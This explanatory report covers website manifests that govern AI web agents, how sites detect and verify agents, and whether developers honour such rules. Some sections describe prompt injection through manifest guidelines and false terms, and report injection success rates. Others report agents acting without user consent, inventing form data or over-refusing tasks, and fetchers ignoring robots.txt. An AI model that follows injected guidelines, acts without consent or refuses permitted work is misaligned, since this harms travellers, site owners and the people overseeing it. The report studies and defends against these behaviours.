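| Claude, told to ignore the rules | 99.7% | 98.5% | 1.2 |
| Gemini, told to comply | 26.8% | 12.6% | 14.2 |
| Gemini, rules pasted in | 75.2% | 1.5% | 73.7 |
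| People, neutral prompt | 48.9% | 38.9% | 10.0 |
| People, full rules and legal warning | 65.1% | 45.8% | 19.3 |

The paper's abstract cites Claude's 98.5% over-refusal rate without mentioning that it comes from the prompt telling agents to ignore the rules. Claude refused almost every site under that prompt, whether or not the site had a ban. The researchers suspect that the wording triggered its safety mechanisms. When the rules were pasted in, Claude wrongly refused only 8.2% of the time.

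The figures for people come from 180 participants, who each decided whether to press a "scrape" button for 15 sites. Under the strong legal warning, people and agents complied at roughly similar rates. Under the neutral prompt, people complied about half the time and most agents almost never did, so the abstract's description of their compliance as comparable doesn't hold there. People also refused to scrape many sites that had no ban, so they were cautious but not very accurate. They complied 67.1% of the time when they had read the terms and 55.7% when they hadn't.

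Scraping differs from clicking under a manifest in ways that could matter. In this test, an agent could comply only by abandoning its task, while the airline's guideline about showing the full price just adds a step. The tested models are also out of date, since Anthropic has released Claude Opus 5 and another pair of models, which came out in November according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Newer models may comply more often, but greater ability alone doesn't ensure it, because an agent that is better at finishing tasks could also be better at getting past obstacles.

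### Agents under company policies

*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024), an older test from IBM, is closer to what a manifest covers. It had agents click through three business applications, including a customer database and GitLab, a service for managing software projects. Each of the 375 tasks came with written policies, such as a rule to ask the user before deleting a record. The agents received the policies again with every new view of the page.

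Three agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed an average of 24.3% of the tasks, but only 15.0% without breaking a policy, so about 38% of the completed tasks involved a violation. The share of tasks completed without a violation fell from 18.2% with one policy to 7.1% with five or more, although the number of policies had little effect on overall completion. A site that writes a guideline for every minor preference may make agents less likely to follow all of the important ones.

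In about 70% of the violations, the agent either acted without the user's consent or improvised, for example by inventing data for a form. The number of consent failures may be somewhat overstated, because software judged whether the agent's question resembled a set wording. Even so, these failures are a good reason for the airline to require approval through `human_in_the_loop` rather than a guideline, because the driver can then stop the click even if the model doesn't ask.

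Web agents have improved greatly since GPT-4o. All seven agents that Wang and colleagues tested in 2026 completed every task, but the tasks included no written policies, so the results don't show whether agents have become better at following them.

Levy and colleagues ranked the company's policies above the user's preferences, and the user's preferences above the task. That order makes sense when an employer provides the agent, but a travel assistant works for the traveller, and the airline is an outsider with its own interests. Developers have to decide how far a MUST rule in the airline's manifest should override what the traveller asked for.

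A second model could check whether the agent is following the guidelines. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) introduces PolicyGuardBench, a set of about 60,000 examples for testing how well models detect violations. Each example contains a policy, a record of a web agent's actions, and a label for whether those actions violate the policy. The records cover a series of steps, whereas the driver checks one action at a time.

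Enforcing the airline's rule against holding seats on several flights requires this wider view, because each click on the booking button may be acceptable by itself. The second model would have to review the run so far before each new booking. If it checked only finished runs, it would find the violation after the agent had taken the seats.

### Prompt injection through guidelines

A guideline works only if the model acts on text that a website wrote, and prompt injection exploits the same behaviour. Marro and colleagues reply that manifests don't create a fundamentally new kind of risk, because a manifest formalises one more source of instructions for the agent to weigh against its own policies, its operator's limits and the user's intent. Browser agents already face many such sources, and Anthropic lists web pages, embedded documents, advertisements and scripts among those that could contain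 malicious instructions.

A manifest is in some ways easier to defend against than an ordinary page, because it is a short file at a known address that software can inspect before it reaches the model. A stranger who can post a review on an airline's site also usually can't edit its manifest.

But the reply doesn't account for the authority that a guideline has. A model can learn to ignore any instruction in a customer review, but it can't ignore every guideline, so it has to judge each one by its content. Suppose the airline publishes a guideline that agents MUST add travel insurance before paying. This could be a genuine condition of a package fare or a way of selling insurance that travellers don't need, and the agent can't tell which from the sentence alone.

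The scraping test suggests that models may too readily trust a copy of a site's rules included in a prompt. Claude fetched robots.txt from the site every time when the prompt contained only links, but only 1.6% of the time when the prompt also contained the text of the rules and a legal warning. Imperial and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this by putting false terms into the prompt. An agent's software should fetch the manifest directly from the site and not accept a copy from another page or a message.

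The A2WF Community Group requires that agents never treat a text field as an instruction, which is the opposite of how guidelines work. The easiest way to guarantee this is for the software to remove the notes in these fields before the model reads the file. Once a note is in the prompt, only the model's training keeps it from acting on the note. Agent-permissions.json would have to give up guidelines to take this approach. Even then, some of the manifest's text would still reach the model, because it also reads the descriptions in the `api` field when it plans a task.

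Agents that use siteai.json must also reject a policy served from a different domain unless the site explicitly refers to it. Marro and colleagues don't set a similar limit on where a page's link tag may point. A cautious developer could accept only manifests from the airline's own domain.

### How often injection succeeds

Anthropic reported much lower attack success rates in July 2026, before it released its November models, than in February, although the tests were different. Its February system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the Claude model in the scraping test, gave a single attack a 17.8% success rate when the agent operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, according to VentureBeat. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, every attack failed.

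In its July system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that resistance to prompt injection, including in browser use, had improved more than any other part of agentic safety. According to The Decoder's report on the card, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

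No attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios, which is a strong result, but if the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3% (at 95% confidence). Real attackers also choose whatever works instead of sampling at random, and they can keep trying. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Other tests give less reassuring results. The security company PromptArmor reports in *FrontierBreach* that its attacks have succeeded against frontier models from every provider, though not all of the business workflows it attacked were browser tasks. Researchers at the University of Washington tested seven AI browsers in early 2026. In four of them, an injection on one page could make the agent read data from another site, according to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent*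 (2026).

None of these rates applies directly to manifests. A model that resists instructions hidden in a web page may still follow a harmful guideline, because its developer has told it to obey guidelines. Measuring this would require a test with both legitimate and harmful guidelines, and separate scores for following the legitimate ones and refusing the harmful ones.

Resource rules can limit the damage in the meantime, because the driver's check doesn't depend on the model's judgement. For example, a bank could forbid `read_content` on its account pages. If the agent's software hid those pages from the model, as AC4A hides protected elements, a prompt injection on a shop's website couldn't make the agent read the customer's balance.

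Developers could also let guidelines block actions but never start them. A separate model with no access to the browser would read the guidelines and approve or veto each action the agent proposed. If an airline told agents they MUST add insurance, this model could stop the payment, but it couldn't buy the insurance. The traveller would see why the booking had stopped and could decide whether to accept the airline's condition.

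## How can a website tell whether an agent is following the manifest?

A website can check only some of the manifest's rules, and only for visitors it knows to be agents. Each request to the airline's server has a method such as GET or POST, a URL, headers and sometimes form data, and the server can log when the request arrived and from which network address. Scripts on the airline's pages can add telemetry, a record of clicks, scrolling, typing and mouse movements. The airline never receives the agent's instructions or its conversation with the traveller, so it has to judge compliance from what the agent does on the site.

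### Which rules leave evidence

| Rule | What the airline can observe | Can it check the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Don't submit the cancellation form | A POST request | Largely |
| Try to book at most 10 times an hour | The number and times of the requests | Yes, if it knows which ones came from the same agent |
| Pay only between 08:00 and 20:00 UTC | The time of the request | Yes |
| Don't click a menu | A click, if a page script reports it | Only through telemetry |
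| Don't read the customer reviews | The request for the page | No |
| Ask a person before paying | The payment request | No |
| Don't hold seats on several flights | Its own booking records | Largely, if the bookings name the traveller |
| Show the traveller the full price | Nothing | No |

Even where the airline can check a rule, it can see the result of an action more clearly than the method. For example, a manifest might let agents click the booking button but forbid them to submit the form directly, and both actions can produce the same POST request. A script on the page can sometimes distinguish a click from a direct submission, because a click normally triggers an event first. But the agent's software could block the script or generate the event itself.

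The server receives nothing when an agent reads a loaded page, but the airline could detect some reading by leaving the reviews out of the page and sending them only on request. It can't detect human confirmation this way, because that happens on the traveller's device. An agent that pays a fifth of a second after the payment page loads probably didn't ask the traveller, but one that waits 20 seconds may have asked or may just be slow.

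The server's log also records who downloads the manifest. A download is weak evidence of compliance, since an agent can fetch the file and ignore it. A missing download is also weak evidence that an agent isn't complying, because it may be using a saved copy.

A trap would test compliance more directly. Wang and colleagues report that commercial bot detectors use honeypots, which are decoys that only a program is likely to touch. The airline could add a link that people can't see and use the manifest to forbid agents to follow it. A compliant agent's driver would refuse to follow the link, so a visitor that did would probably be a program that ignores the manifest. The airline would have to hide the link from screen readers too, or blind customers might follow it. An agent that never tried the link would pass the test even if it hadn't read the manifest.

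### Rate limits across many agents

The example rules by Marro and colleagues limit each agent instance to 10 clicks an hour on a "Post" button. If 5,000 instances use a forum at once, they can make 50,000 posts an hour, or about 14 a second, without breaking the rule.

The right posting limit for each agent instance depends on how many instances are active, which the site owner has to guess when writing the manifest. Suppose a forum can handle 5,000 posts an hour. If 5,000 instances are active, the limit has to be one post an hour each. If only 50 are active, the same limit allows just 50 posts an hour in total, although the forum could accept 100 from each instance.

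A server can't easily count the agent instances that visit it. If the limit is 10 posts an hour per instance, 200 posts from one network address in an hour could come from 20 compliant instances or from one that posted 20 times its limit. Agents that run on the same cloud service may share an address, and an agent that starts with a fresh browser has no cookie from its last visit by which the server could recognize it. Counting by account works better, but only where visitors log in.

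A forum in this position needs an overall cap on its own server, and the manifest has no field for one. The cap protects the server, but one agent could use up everyone's allowance. To divide the allowance fairly, the forum has to know who is sending the requests.

### How Web Bot Auth identifies a sender

Web Bot Auth lets an automated client sign its requests, so that a site can recognise the sender without relying on a name or network address. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the protocol. A signed booking request might look like this, with line breaks added and the long values shortened:

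```
POST /booking HTTP/1.1
Host: air.example
Content-Digest: sha-256=:X48E...:
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://assistant.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "@method" "@path"
    "content-digest" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796464800; expires=1796465100;
    keyid="NFcW..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:k2qG...:
```

The process has five steps:

1. **Publish a key.** The agent's operator creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key. It puts the public key in a directory at `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory` on its own domain.
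2. **Sign the request.** The agent lists the parts of the request it is signing in `Signature-Input` and uses the private key to calculate the value in `Signature`. The `Signature-Agent` header tells the airline where to find the public key.
3. **Find the key.** The airline's server downloads the directory, unless it already has a copy, and picks the key that matches `keyid`. A company such as Cloudflare can do this on the airline's behalf.
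4. **Verify the signature.** The server checks the signature against the public key and the request it received. If someone has changed a signed part, the check fails. The server also checks the expiry time, which is five minutes after signing in this example.
5. **Apply a policy.** The server now has a verified web address for the sender. The airline can log it, block it or give it a rate limit.

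The signature in the example covers more than the protocol requires. An agent can sign just the airline's domain and the `Signature-Agent` entry, but anyone who obtained that signature could then attach it to a different request to the airline until it expired. For example, a signature made for a seat lookup would also work on a payment. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry time of no more than 24 hours, which is a long time for a payment. An airline that accepts signed bookings should require a signature that also covers the method, the path and a digest of the form data. It can refuse a request with a 403 and use the `Accept-Signature` header to ask for a new signature.

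The protocol is further along than any of the manifest formats, because an IETF working group has adopted it. The group's first version is dated 1 September 2026 and expires on 5 March 2027. Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google, intend it to become an internet standard, but it is still a draft. Some existing software sends an older form of the `Signature-Agent` header, which servers may accept.

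### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at `assistant.example` signed those parts of the request. If the airline knows which company runs that address, it knows which operator sent the request. According to Meunier and Major, the signature doesn't show whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. For example, an agent can sign a payment that the traveller never approved.

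An authenticated agent identity doesn't show that the sender is an AI agent. *Proof-of-Agentness* points out that an ordinary script can use one, just as a program can log in with a person's password.

Signatures help with rate limits. The airline could allow each operator 2,000 booking attempts an hour, however many instances it runs. But if one operator sends 40,000 attempts, the airline can't tell whether 4,000 instances each made 10 or a few made thousands. The airline could separate this traffic only if the operator gave each instance or customer its own identity. According to Cloudflare, Amazon wants each customer of AgentCore, its service for running agents, to sign separately.

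An operator that has lost the airline's trust can also drop its address and register another. Meunier and Major designed the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognise them, and they don't try to prevent operators from switching addresses. The airline could make all unfamiliar addresses share one small booking allowance, so that an operator can't get extra bookings by registering a new address.

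Web Bot Auth also lets an agent sign other headers, including one that states its intent. The airline could ask agents to sign a statement that the traveller approved a fare of €184. The statement might be false, but the airline would have a signed record if the traveller later disputed the payment.

Most requests have no signature, and Meunier and Major warn that a missing signature doesn't show whether the sender is a person or a program, or whether it is trying to hide.

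### Agents in a person's own browser

The first operators Cloudflare classed as signed agents were ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Their customers use remote browsers, which run on a company's servers, according to Cloudflare's *The age of agents*. An agent can also run in the browser on the traveller's own computer. Its requests then come from the traveller's home network, with the traveller's cookies and the browser's usual name.

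The traveller and the agent may take turns. The traveller logs in, the agent finds a flight, and the traveller presses the payment button. The manifest applies only to what the agent does, but the server receives one continuous session.

Many of these agents don't identify themselves. Wang and colleagues reported in May 2026 that Atlas, Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern didn't take part in Web Bot Auth. They also sent seven agents to a test site with the AI-blocking controls in Cloudflare's free plan turned on, and only Manus couldn't complete the tasks. Manus was on Cloudflare's list of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably blocked it because it identified itself. Cloudflare also blocked some requests from the companies behind Claude for Chrome and Comet, but these came from the companies' servers rather than the users' browsers.

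### Detecting agents by behaviour

If a visitor gives no name or signature, a site can look at how it uses the page. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the agents' mouse pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked, while people's pointers moved across the page. Some agents pasted text into forms, and others typed with only a few milliseconds between keystrokes.

Several studies have trained software to recognise such patterns. Wang and colleagues compared their seven agents with 56 students. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) combined behaviour with network connection details to distinguish six agents from people and traditional crawlers. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on recordings of people, simulated bots and a Claude agent. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) tried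 to identify which of 14 language models was operating the browser.

Most of the results below are F1 scores, which fall when a detector misses cases or raises false alarms. A perfect score is 1.

| Study | Result in the main test | Result in a harder or different test |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | F1 above 0.99 from behaviour alone | 0.63 to 0.80 on a type of task missing from the training data |
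| Kang and colleagues | 100% accuracy | F1 just over 0.6 after three requests |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Every agent detected | 30 to 39% of agents passed as human when three of the detectors could answer only "human" or "bot" |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | F1 of up to 0.96 for a single model | Near chance when the software around the model changed |

Adding browser details such as fonts and screen size raised Wang and colleagues' scores on unfamiliar tasks to between 0.93 and 0.97. But the detector needed about a minute of activity to perform best, or about three minutes if it used behaviour alone. Since the agents typically finished within three minutes, the airline might not recognise an agent until after it had booked.

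The perfect detection rate in Choudhary and colleagues' study held even when the agent replayed real people's mouse movements. The detector picked up traces of Playwright, a common tool for controlling browsers that doesn't produce all the signals a physical mouse does. An agent using a different tool might not leave those traces. The people in the study also solved CAPTCHAs, whereas the agent filled in forms and read pages, so the detector may have partly learned the difference between the tasks.

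Even a small error rate can flag many people on a busy site. Suppose the airline gets 100,000 visits a day, 2,000 of them from agents, and its detector catches every agent but wrongly flags 1% of people. It would flag 980 people along with the 2,000 agents, so about a third of the flagged visitors would be human. Some people are also harder to recognise as human. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) gives the example of a visually impaired person with a screen reader, whose use of a page may not match the patterns that detectors use to identify humans.

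Developers can also change their agents. Wang and colleagues expect an arms race in which agents learn to type and scroll more like people. Random delays made it harder for Lugoloobi and colleagues to identify a model, but their detector largely recovered after they retrained it on recordings that included the delays.

None of these detectors measures compliance, because an agent that obeys every rule may move the pointer exactly like one that ignores the manifest. The airline has to combine the detector's estimate with evidence of a broken rule, such as a cancellation. Cloudflare's tool Precursor monitors a visitor's whole session, according to The Next Web's *The web is now mostly bots*, but its purpose is to catch sophisticated bots.

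### What happens to agents that identify themselves

*Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) tested how 555 merchants' sites treated automated visitors that gave their real name. The test, run on 30 September 2026, used a simple program that downloads pages and a browser without a visible window. Both included a link to the company running the test in their requests, and neither tried to get past a block.

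Both clients could read the home page at 391 sites (70.5%), but neither could at 105 (18.9%). The failures were much more common in some sectors:

| Sector | Sites whose home page neither client could read |
|---|---|
| Travel and mobility | 42.9% (15 of 35) |
| Retail | 29.2% |
| Lodging and hospitality | 8.4% |
| Sports and venues | 8.0% |

Not all of these failures were deliberate refusals. Some sites didn't respond or sent an almost empty page, and 76 of the 555 challenged or refused both clients. The travel figure also comes from a small sample. Three of four large merchants examined more closely refused both clients at their offer pages, but an AI assistant working in a person's ordinary browser could read all three sites.

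The census doesn't show that sites refused the test clients for identifying themselves honestly, because the researchers didn't send the same requests under a browser's name. Chen and colleagues made that comparison on popular sites that admitted Chrome. Those sites refused well-known AI names 18 to 28% of the time, an unfamiliar bot 5.7% of the time and Firefox 0.5% of the time. The census's test clients also had unfamiliar names, so many of the refusals in the census probably had another cause, such as signs of automation in the connection. Merchants may also guard their sites more closely than owners of other popular sites do.

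Even so, a developer gains little by announcing an agent whose identity sites can't verify. An agent that runs in the traveller's browser can follow the manifest without announcing itself. It then avoids the refusals, but the airline can't see that it is complying or reward it for doing so. Amazon has already sued Perplexity over a shopping agent that didn't announce itself.

Verification can reduce how often sites refuse an agent. In Chen and colleagues' test, Anthropic's real fetcher received 77% of the pages that sites had refused to an imitation of it. If other verified agents did as well, refusals would fall from about one site in five to about one in twenty. Agents posing as Chrome would still be refused less often, so sites that want agents to sign their requests need to offer something in return. For example, the airline could give verified agents a higher booking limit. De Valois-Franklin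 and colleagues suggest repeating their census with signed requests to measure how much difference verification makes to merchants.

A site that blocks agents may also stop them from reading its rules. At 63 of the 555 sites, the server refused the request for robots.txt or returned an error for too many requests. A firewall set up this way could also block agent-permissions.json, so the airline should let any visitor download that file.

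### Privacy

Signing every request makes an agent easier to track. Meunier and Major accept that their protocol reduces anonymity and advise operators to use keys that represent a company or a role rather than a person. If thousands of travellers use the same assistant, its signature shows the airline only which company runs it. Someone running a personal agent from their own domain has much less protection, because every site the agent visits would see the same domain. Cloudflare notes that AgentCore's separate signatures identify its customers and not individual users, but if a customer has only one user, sites could track that user in the same way.

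Detecting agents by their behaviour also reduces privacy, since a site has to record its human visitors to compare them with agents. Kang and colleagues cite a study of 150,000 people in which users lost 78 to 85% of their anonymity within the first 60 seconds of browsing. Lugoloobi and colleagues warn that knowing which model drives an agent can also help an attacker choose a prompt injection that works on it.

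Anonymous tokens could let a site limit agents without identifying them. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that separates wanted from unwanted traffic without tying a request to its sender. Privacy Pass, an existing standard, works similarly. An issuer that has some reason to trust a client gives it tokens, which the client presents to websites. A site can check that a token is genuine but can't link it to the client that received it. sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) describes a draft extension, Anonymous Rate-Limit Credentials, that lets sites cap how often a client uses its credential.

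This would solve part of the forum's problem. If an issuer gave each person a credential for 10 posts an hour, someone who started 5,000 agents would still get only 10 posts an hour. But 5,000 people with one agent each could make 50,000, so the forum would also need its overall cap. The issuer would have to stop anyone from collecting thousands of credentials, which would give it power over who can use the web anonymously.

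### Who decides which agents get in

In June 2026, Cloudflare announced a token scheme called PACT with the makers of Chrome, Edge and Firefox. TechSpot (2026) describes it as a way for a site to learn whether to welcome a visitor without identifying the visitor. ai.rud.is (2026) objects that PACT has no open governance model, although its tokens would come from organisations with "strong knowledge of personhood". The same critic disputes the need for PACT, because agents are the smallest category of bot in Cloudflare's data. However, Cloudflare may be undercounting agents, since it can't count those it mistakes for people.

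Web Bot Auth faces a similar objection. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, supports signed requests but argues that the rollout lets Cloudflare both judge agents and control their access. Tech Policy Press argues more broadly against Cloudflare's control over AI access, and puts the company's share of the market for bot protection and related software at over 82%. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) says identification could create a two-tiered web, in which trusted agents get access and anonymous ones face restrictions.

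The protocol itself doesn't need a gatekeeper, because any operator can publish a key on its own domain and any site can verify it without a prior agreement. Cloudflare has also proposed a format for registries of agents' keys, which anyone could compile and any site could import. The airline, for example, could use a travel association's registry or keep its own.

But most sites won't want to judge thousands of operators themselves, and many already leave such decisions to a few companies. In the merchant census, researchers identified the bot-management service at 91 of the sites that challenged or refused a client, and 61 of those used the same one. A small developer could publish a valid key and still be shut out of most of those sites until that service recognised the key.

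## Will websites publish manifests, and will agent developers honour them?

So far, hardly any websites seem to publish manifests, and hardly any agent developers seem to honour them. No one appears to have published a count of agent-permissions.json files, and no major agent product is known to read them. The two sides are waiting for each other, because an airline gains nothing from a manifest that agents ignore and a developer gains little from supporting a file that few sites have. The best evidence on whether this could change comes from older and simpler signals, especially robots.txt.

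### How many sites publish rules for AI

In April 2026, Cloudflare measured what popular sites offer to automated visitors. It took the 200,000 most visited domains, removed those that agents have no reason to use, such as ad servers, and scanned the rest (Jesus and Morrison, *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?*).

| What the site publishes | Share of sites |
|---|---|
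| A robots.txt file | 78% |
| Content Signals, a robots.txt line on whether search engines, AI answers and AI training may use the content | 4% |
| Pages in Markdown, a plain text format, for agents that ask for it | 3.9% |
| An MCP Server Card or an API catalog, which lists a site's APIs at a fixed address | Fewer than 15 sites |

The scan didn't look for agent-permissions.json. Server Cards and API catalogs are the closest comparison, because each also requires a site to create a new file at a new address. The API catalog already has a published internet specification, so finishing a specification isn't enough to bring adoption.

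In a newer study of a narrower group, *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) checked the robots.txt files of 569 startups on 7 October. Only 102 of the sites (17.9%) named any AI crawler, and 26 (4.6%) had a Content Signals line. These are young software companies, so their figures can't show a trend since April. Of the 496 sites that returned something at the robots.txt address, 11 sent an ordinary web page, so a count of manifests would have to open each file rather than just check that the address responds.

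Sites can react quickly when they have a reason. By July 2025, almost 21% of the top 1,000 sites had rules for GPTBot in their robots.txt files, according to *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025). OpenAI had introduced that crawler only two years earlier. But site owners only had to add a few lines to a file they already had, and they had some assurance that the rules would work because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all said their bots would honour robots.txt (Cui, Zha and colleagues, 2025). A manifest needs a new file, and no large developer has similarly promised to honour manifests.

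### What AI services do with robots.txt

*Fetch, Read, Reuse* tested AI search services, which fetch web pages to answer a user's question. Chen and colleagues set up two websites with a unique code on each test page, then gave the services a page's address and asked for the code. Each address carried a tag identifying the service, so the researchers could match requests in their server logs to a company even if a request carried a false name. They ran the main tests between 15 September and 10 November 2026 through the developer interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

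| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the fetcher gives | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User | An ordinary browser |
| Typical requests per question | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Requests robots.txt | No | Yes | None found |
| After a temporary error with a request to wait 10 seconds | Retries too soon | Doesn't retry | Sends overlapping requests |

Chen and colleagues conclude that OpenAI and xAI don't honour robots.txt. They inferred this because they saw no requests for the file from either company, and a fetcher can't obey rules it hasn't read unless the company gets them some other way. The test sites allowed every crawler everywhere, so the researchers never saw either company fetch a forbidden page. The evidence against OpenAI is fairly strong, because OpenAI itself warns in its documentation that robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User. The evidence against xAI is weaker, because its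 fetcher looks like a browser and a request for robots.txt can't carry a tag, so the researchers couldn't have recognised such a request from xAI.

The request to wait is an HTTP header called Retry-After, which an overloaded server sends to delay further requests. No service waited and then tried again. Anthropic's failure was less serious because it gave up after one attempt, which put no extra load on the server. OpenAI retried before the ten seconds were up, and xAI sent five to seven overlapping requests for each question.

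The services also keep copies of what they fetch. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all reused pages fetched for one customer to answer another customer's question, and they mostly ignored the headers that specify how long a copy stays valid. OpenAI's answers could stay out of date for about half an hour after a page changed, and Anthropic's and xAI's for a day or more. If an airline changes its fares every hour, assistants could therefore quote yesterday's price.

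From 17 October, partway through the study, Anthropic's service no longer reused the researchers' pages marked `no-store`, although it still reused a public page with the same marking. A company can start to respect an existing signal by changing its policy, without new technology, and the same would be true of manifests.

These results show that companies choose which signals to follow, but not how a web agent would treat a rule about a payment form, because these services read pages and don't press buttons. Kim, Bock and colleagues also found selective compliance in *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives* (2025). They put different robots.txt files on their own servers and recorded which self-declared bots fetched and obeyed them. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, bots complied less as the rules became stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file at all.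 If agents behave similarly, the airline could expect them to respect a limit on searches more often than a ban on cancelling.

A low number of robots.txt requests doesn't prove that a crawler ignores the file, though. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) cites data from ScalePost, a company that tracks how AI systems use publishers' sites. Crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests to some 50 publisher properties in 30 days, and only 0.15% were for robots.txt. That still averages about 1,000 downloads per property per day. A crawler can read the file once and then fetch thousands of pages. Claude-User, for example, keeps its copy for about an hour.

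### Why some companies exempt fetches that a user requests

OpenAI's justification is that a person, not an automatic crawl, triggers each ChatGPT-User request. On this view, the fetcher works like a browser, and nobody expects a browser to check robots.txt before opening a page. The robots.txt standard partly supports this argument, since it sets rules for crawlers and doesn't mention user-triggered fetches. According to nohackspod.pages.dev, Google's user-triggered fetchers, including Google-Agent, ignore the file too. However, that page also lists OpenAI's fetchers as compliant, which conflicts with the server logs. Anthropic makes no exception for user-triggered fetches, and xAI's documentation doesn't address the question.

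The comparison with a browser has two weaknesses. A browser shows the page to the person who asked for it, while an AI service passes the page to software, and the person may never see the site. A browser also fetches a page for only one user. Once OpenAI answers other customers from the same copy, its service starts to resemble the search engines that robots.txt was meant for.

A developer couldn't use the same excuse for ignoring agent-permissions.json, because the file covers agents that act for a person. But the developer could make a related argument that the traveller is the one booking the flight and the agent is only a tool, so the airline's rules for agents don't apply. This argument is strongest when the traveller watches and approves each step, and much weaker when the agent works alone for an hour and reports back.

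### The shared opt-out from AI training

In autumn 2026, four of the largest AI companies promised to follow a voluntary rule together. On 30 October, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI said they would honour a single robots.txt instruction against AI training. Kevin Kelley, the Anthropic engineer who wrote the proposal, said the same day that Anthropic had started to build support for it, as Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports. The airline could use it like this:

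```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
```

The first line names a use of the content where robots.txt normally names a crawler. With this group, the airline asks all participating companies not to train on any page outside `/press/`. Before this, it had to find out the name of each company's training crawler and write a separate rule for it. Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* adds no new syntax to robots.txt, and software that doesn't recognise the token skips the group as it would rules for an unfamiliar bot.

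Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027 and Google early that year. OpenAI has said only "in the coming months", and Anthropic has given no date. The IETF hasn't approved the draft.

The draft defines training narrowly, as using a site's content to adjust a generative model's parameters. *One robots.txt line, four AI companies* (Kessler, 2026) points out that an assistant isn't training on a page when it only consults it for an answer. A site that blocks every crawler in its robots.txt has still expressed no preference about training until it adds the new token.

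Publishers' representatives have found other gaps. Paul Bannister of the media company Raptive called the token "window dressing" because the four companies haven't promised to stop buying material from other scrapers or using public collections such as Common Crawl. Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition that works on standards for publishers, objects that the draft treats silence as permission. Meta hasn't committed to the token.

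The opt-out doesn't restrict what agents do. Booking a flight doesn't train a model, so an airline could refuse all training and still have no control over whether agents use its payment button. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* explains that the opt-out governs how content is used, not whether bots can reach it.

Still, the episode is the best precedent supporters of manifests have. Four competitors agreed on one format without waiting for a standards body. If the same four said they would read agent-permissions.json, site owners would immediately have a reason to publish it.

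However, the conditions were unusually favourable. The promise followed years of disputes in courts and standards bodies, according to Cooper's *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026). By June 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority had also imposed a binding requirement on Google to let sites opt out of its AI search features, and Google was testing a control for this, according to PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle*. Agent developers face no comparable pressure to obey rules about which buttons their agents may click.

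Developers probably also gave up little by making the promise, since few sites outside publishing refuse training (18 of 569 in the startup sample). Honouring a manifest would be harder for them, because it can stop an agent in the middle of a task that a customer is paying for.

The companies also decide what happens to a site that refuses. At Google, if a site uses the shared token, the Gemini app also stops drawing on its pages for answers unless the site adds a separate rule to stay in. A developer could similarly recommend other airlines to travellers whenever the rules in one airline's manifest were inconvenient.

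### Which sites would gain from a manifest

Marro and colleagues expect the most interest in manifests from sites that make money by providing a service or information, and the least from sites that depend on people's attention. The evidence supports their reasoning but does not fully support their prediction.

**Shops and booking sites** want customers, including those who send an agent. Marro and colleagues observe that many online shops already adapt their pages so that assistants such as ChatGPT will find and recommend their products. The startups in the October sample seem to want to be found too, since only three of the 569 blocked an AI search crawler. But a site can welcome agents without writing anything. Most of these startups don't mention AI crawlers in robots.txt, because crawlers are allowed by default.

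A website needs a manifest when it wants agents to do some things and not others. The airline wants agents to book seats but not hoard them. Many of the shops and travel companies that now block agents are in the same position, if they do so because of a few harmful actions. They would also have to change their firewalls, which would otherwise still block agents that comply with the manifest.

**Public services** have nothing to sell and often want their forms to be easier to use. A benefits office could let agents fill in an application but require the applicant to check the answers before the agent submits it. The office has less leverage than a shop, though, because it has to serve everyone entitled to a benefit, including people who can't manage the form without an assistant. It therefore can't easily block a badly behaved agent, and a manifest would mainly help it with developers who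 want to cooperate.

**Sites funded by advertising** need human visitors because advertisers pay for people's attention, as *aipref update* explains. A newspaper mostly wants either payment from agents or an effective way to refuse them, and a list of permitted clicks provides neither. Digiday reports that several publishers find robots.txt inadequate for similar reasons.

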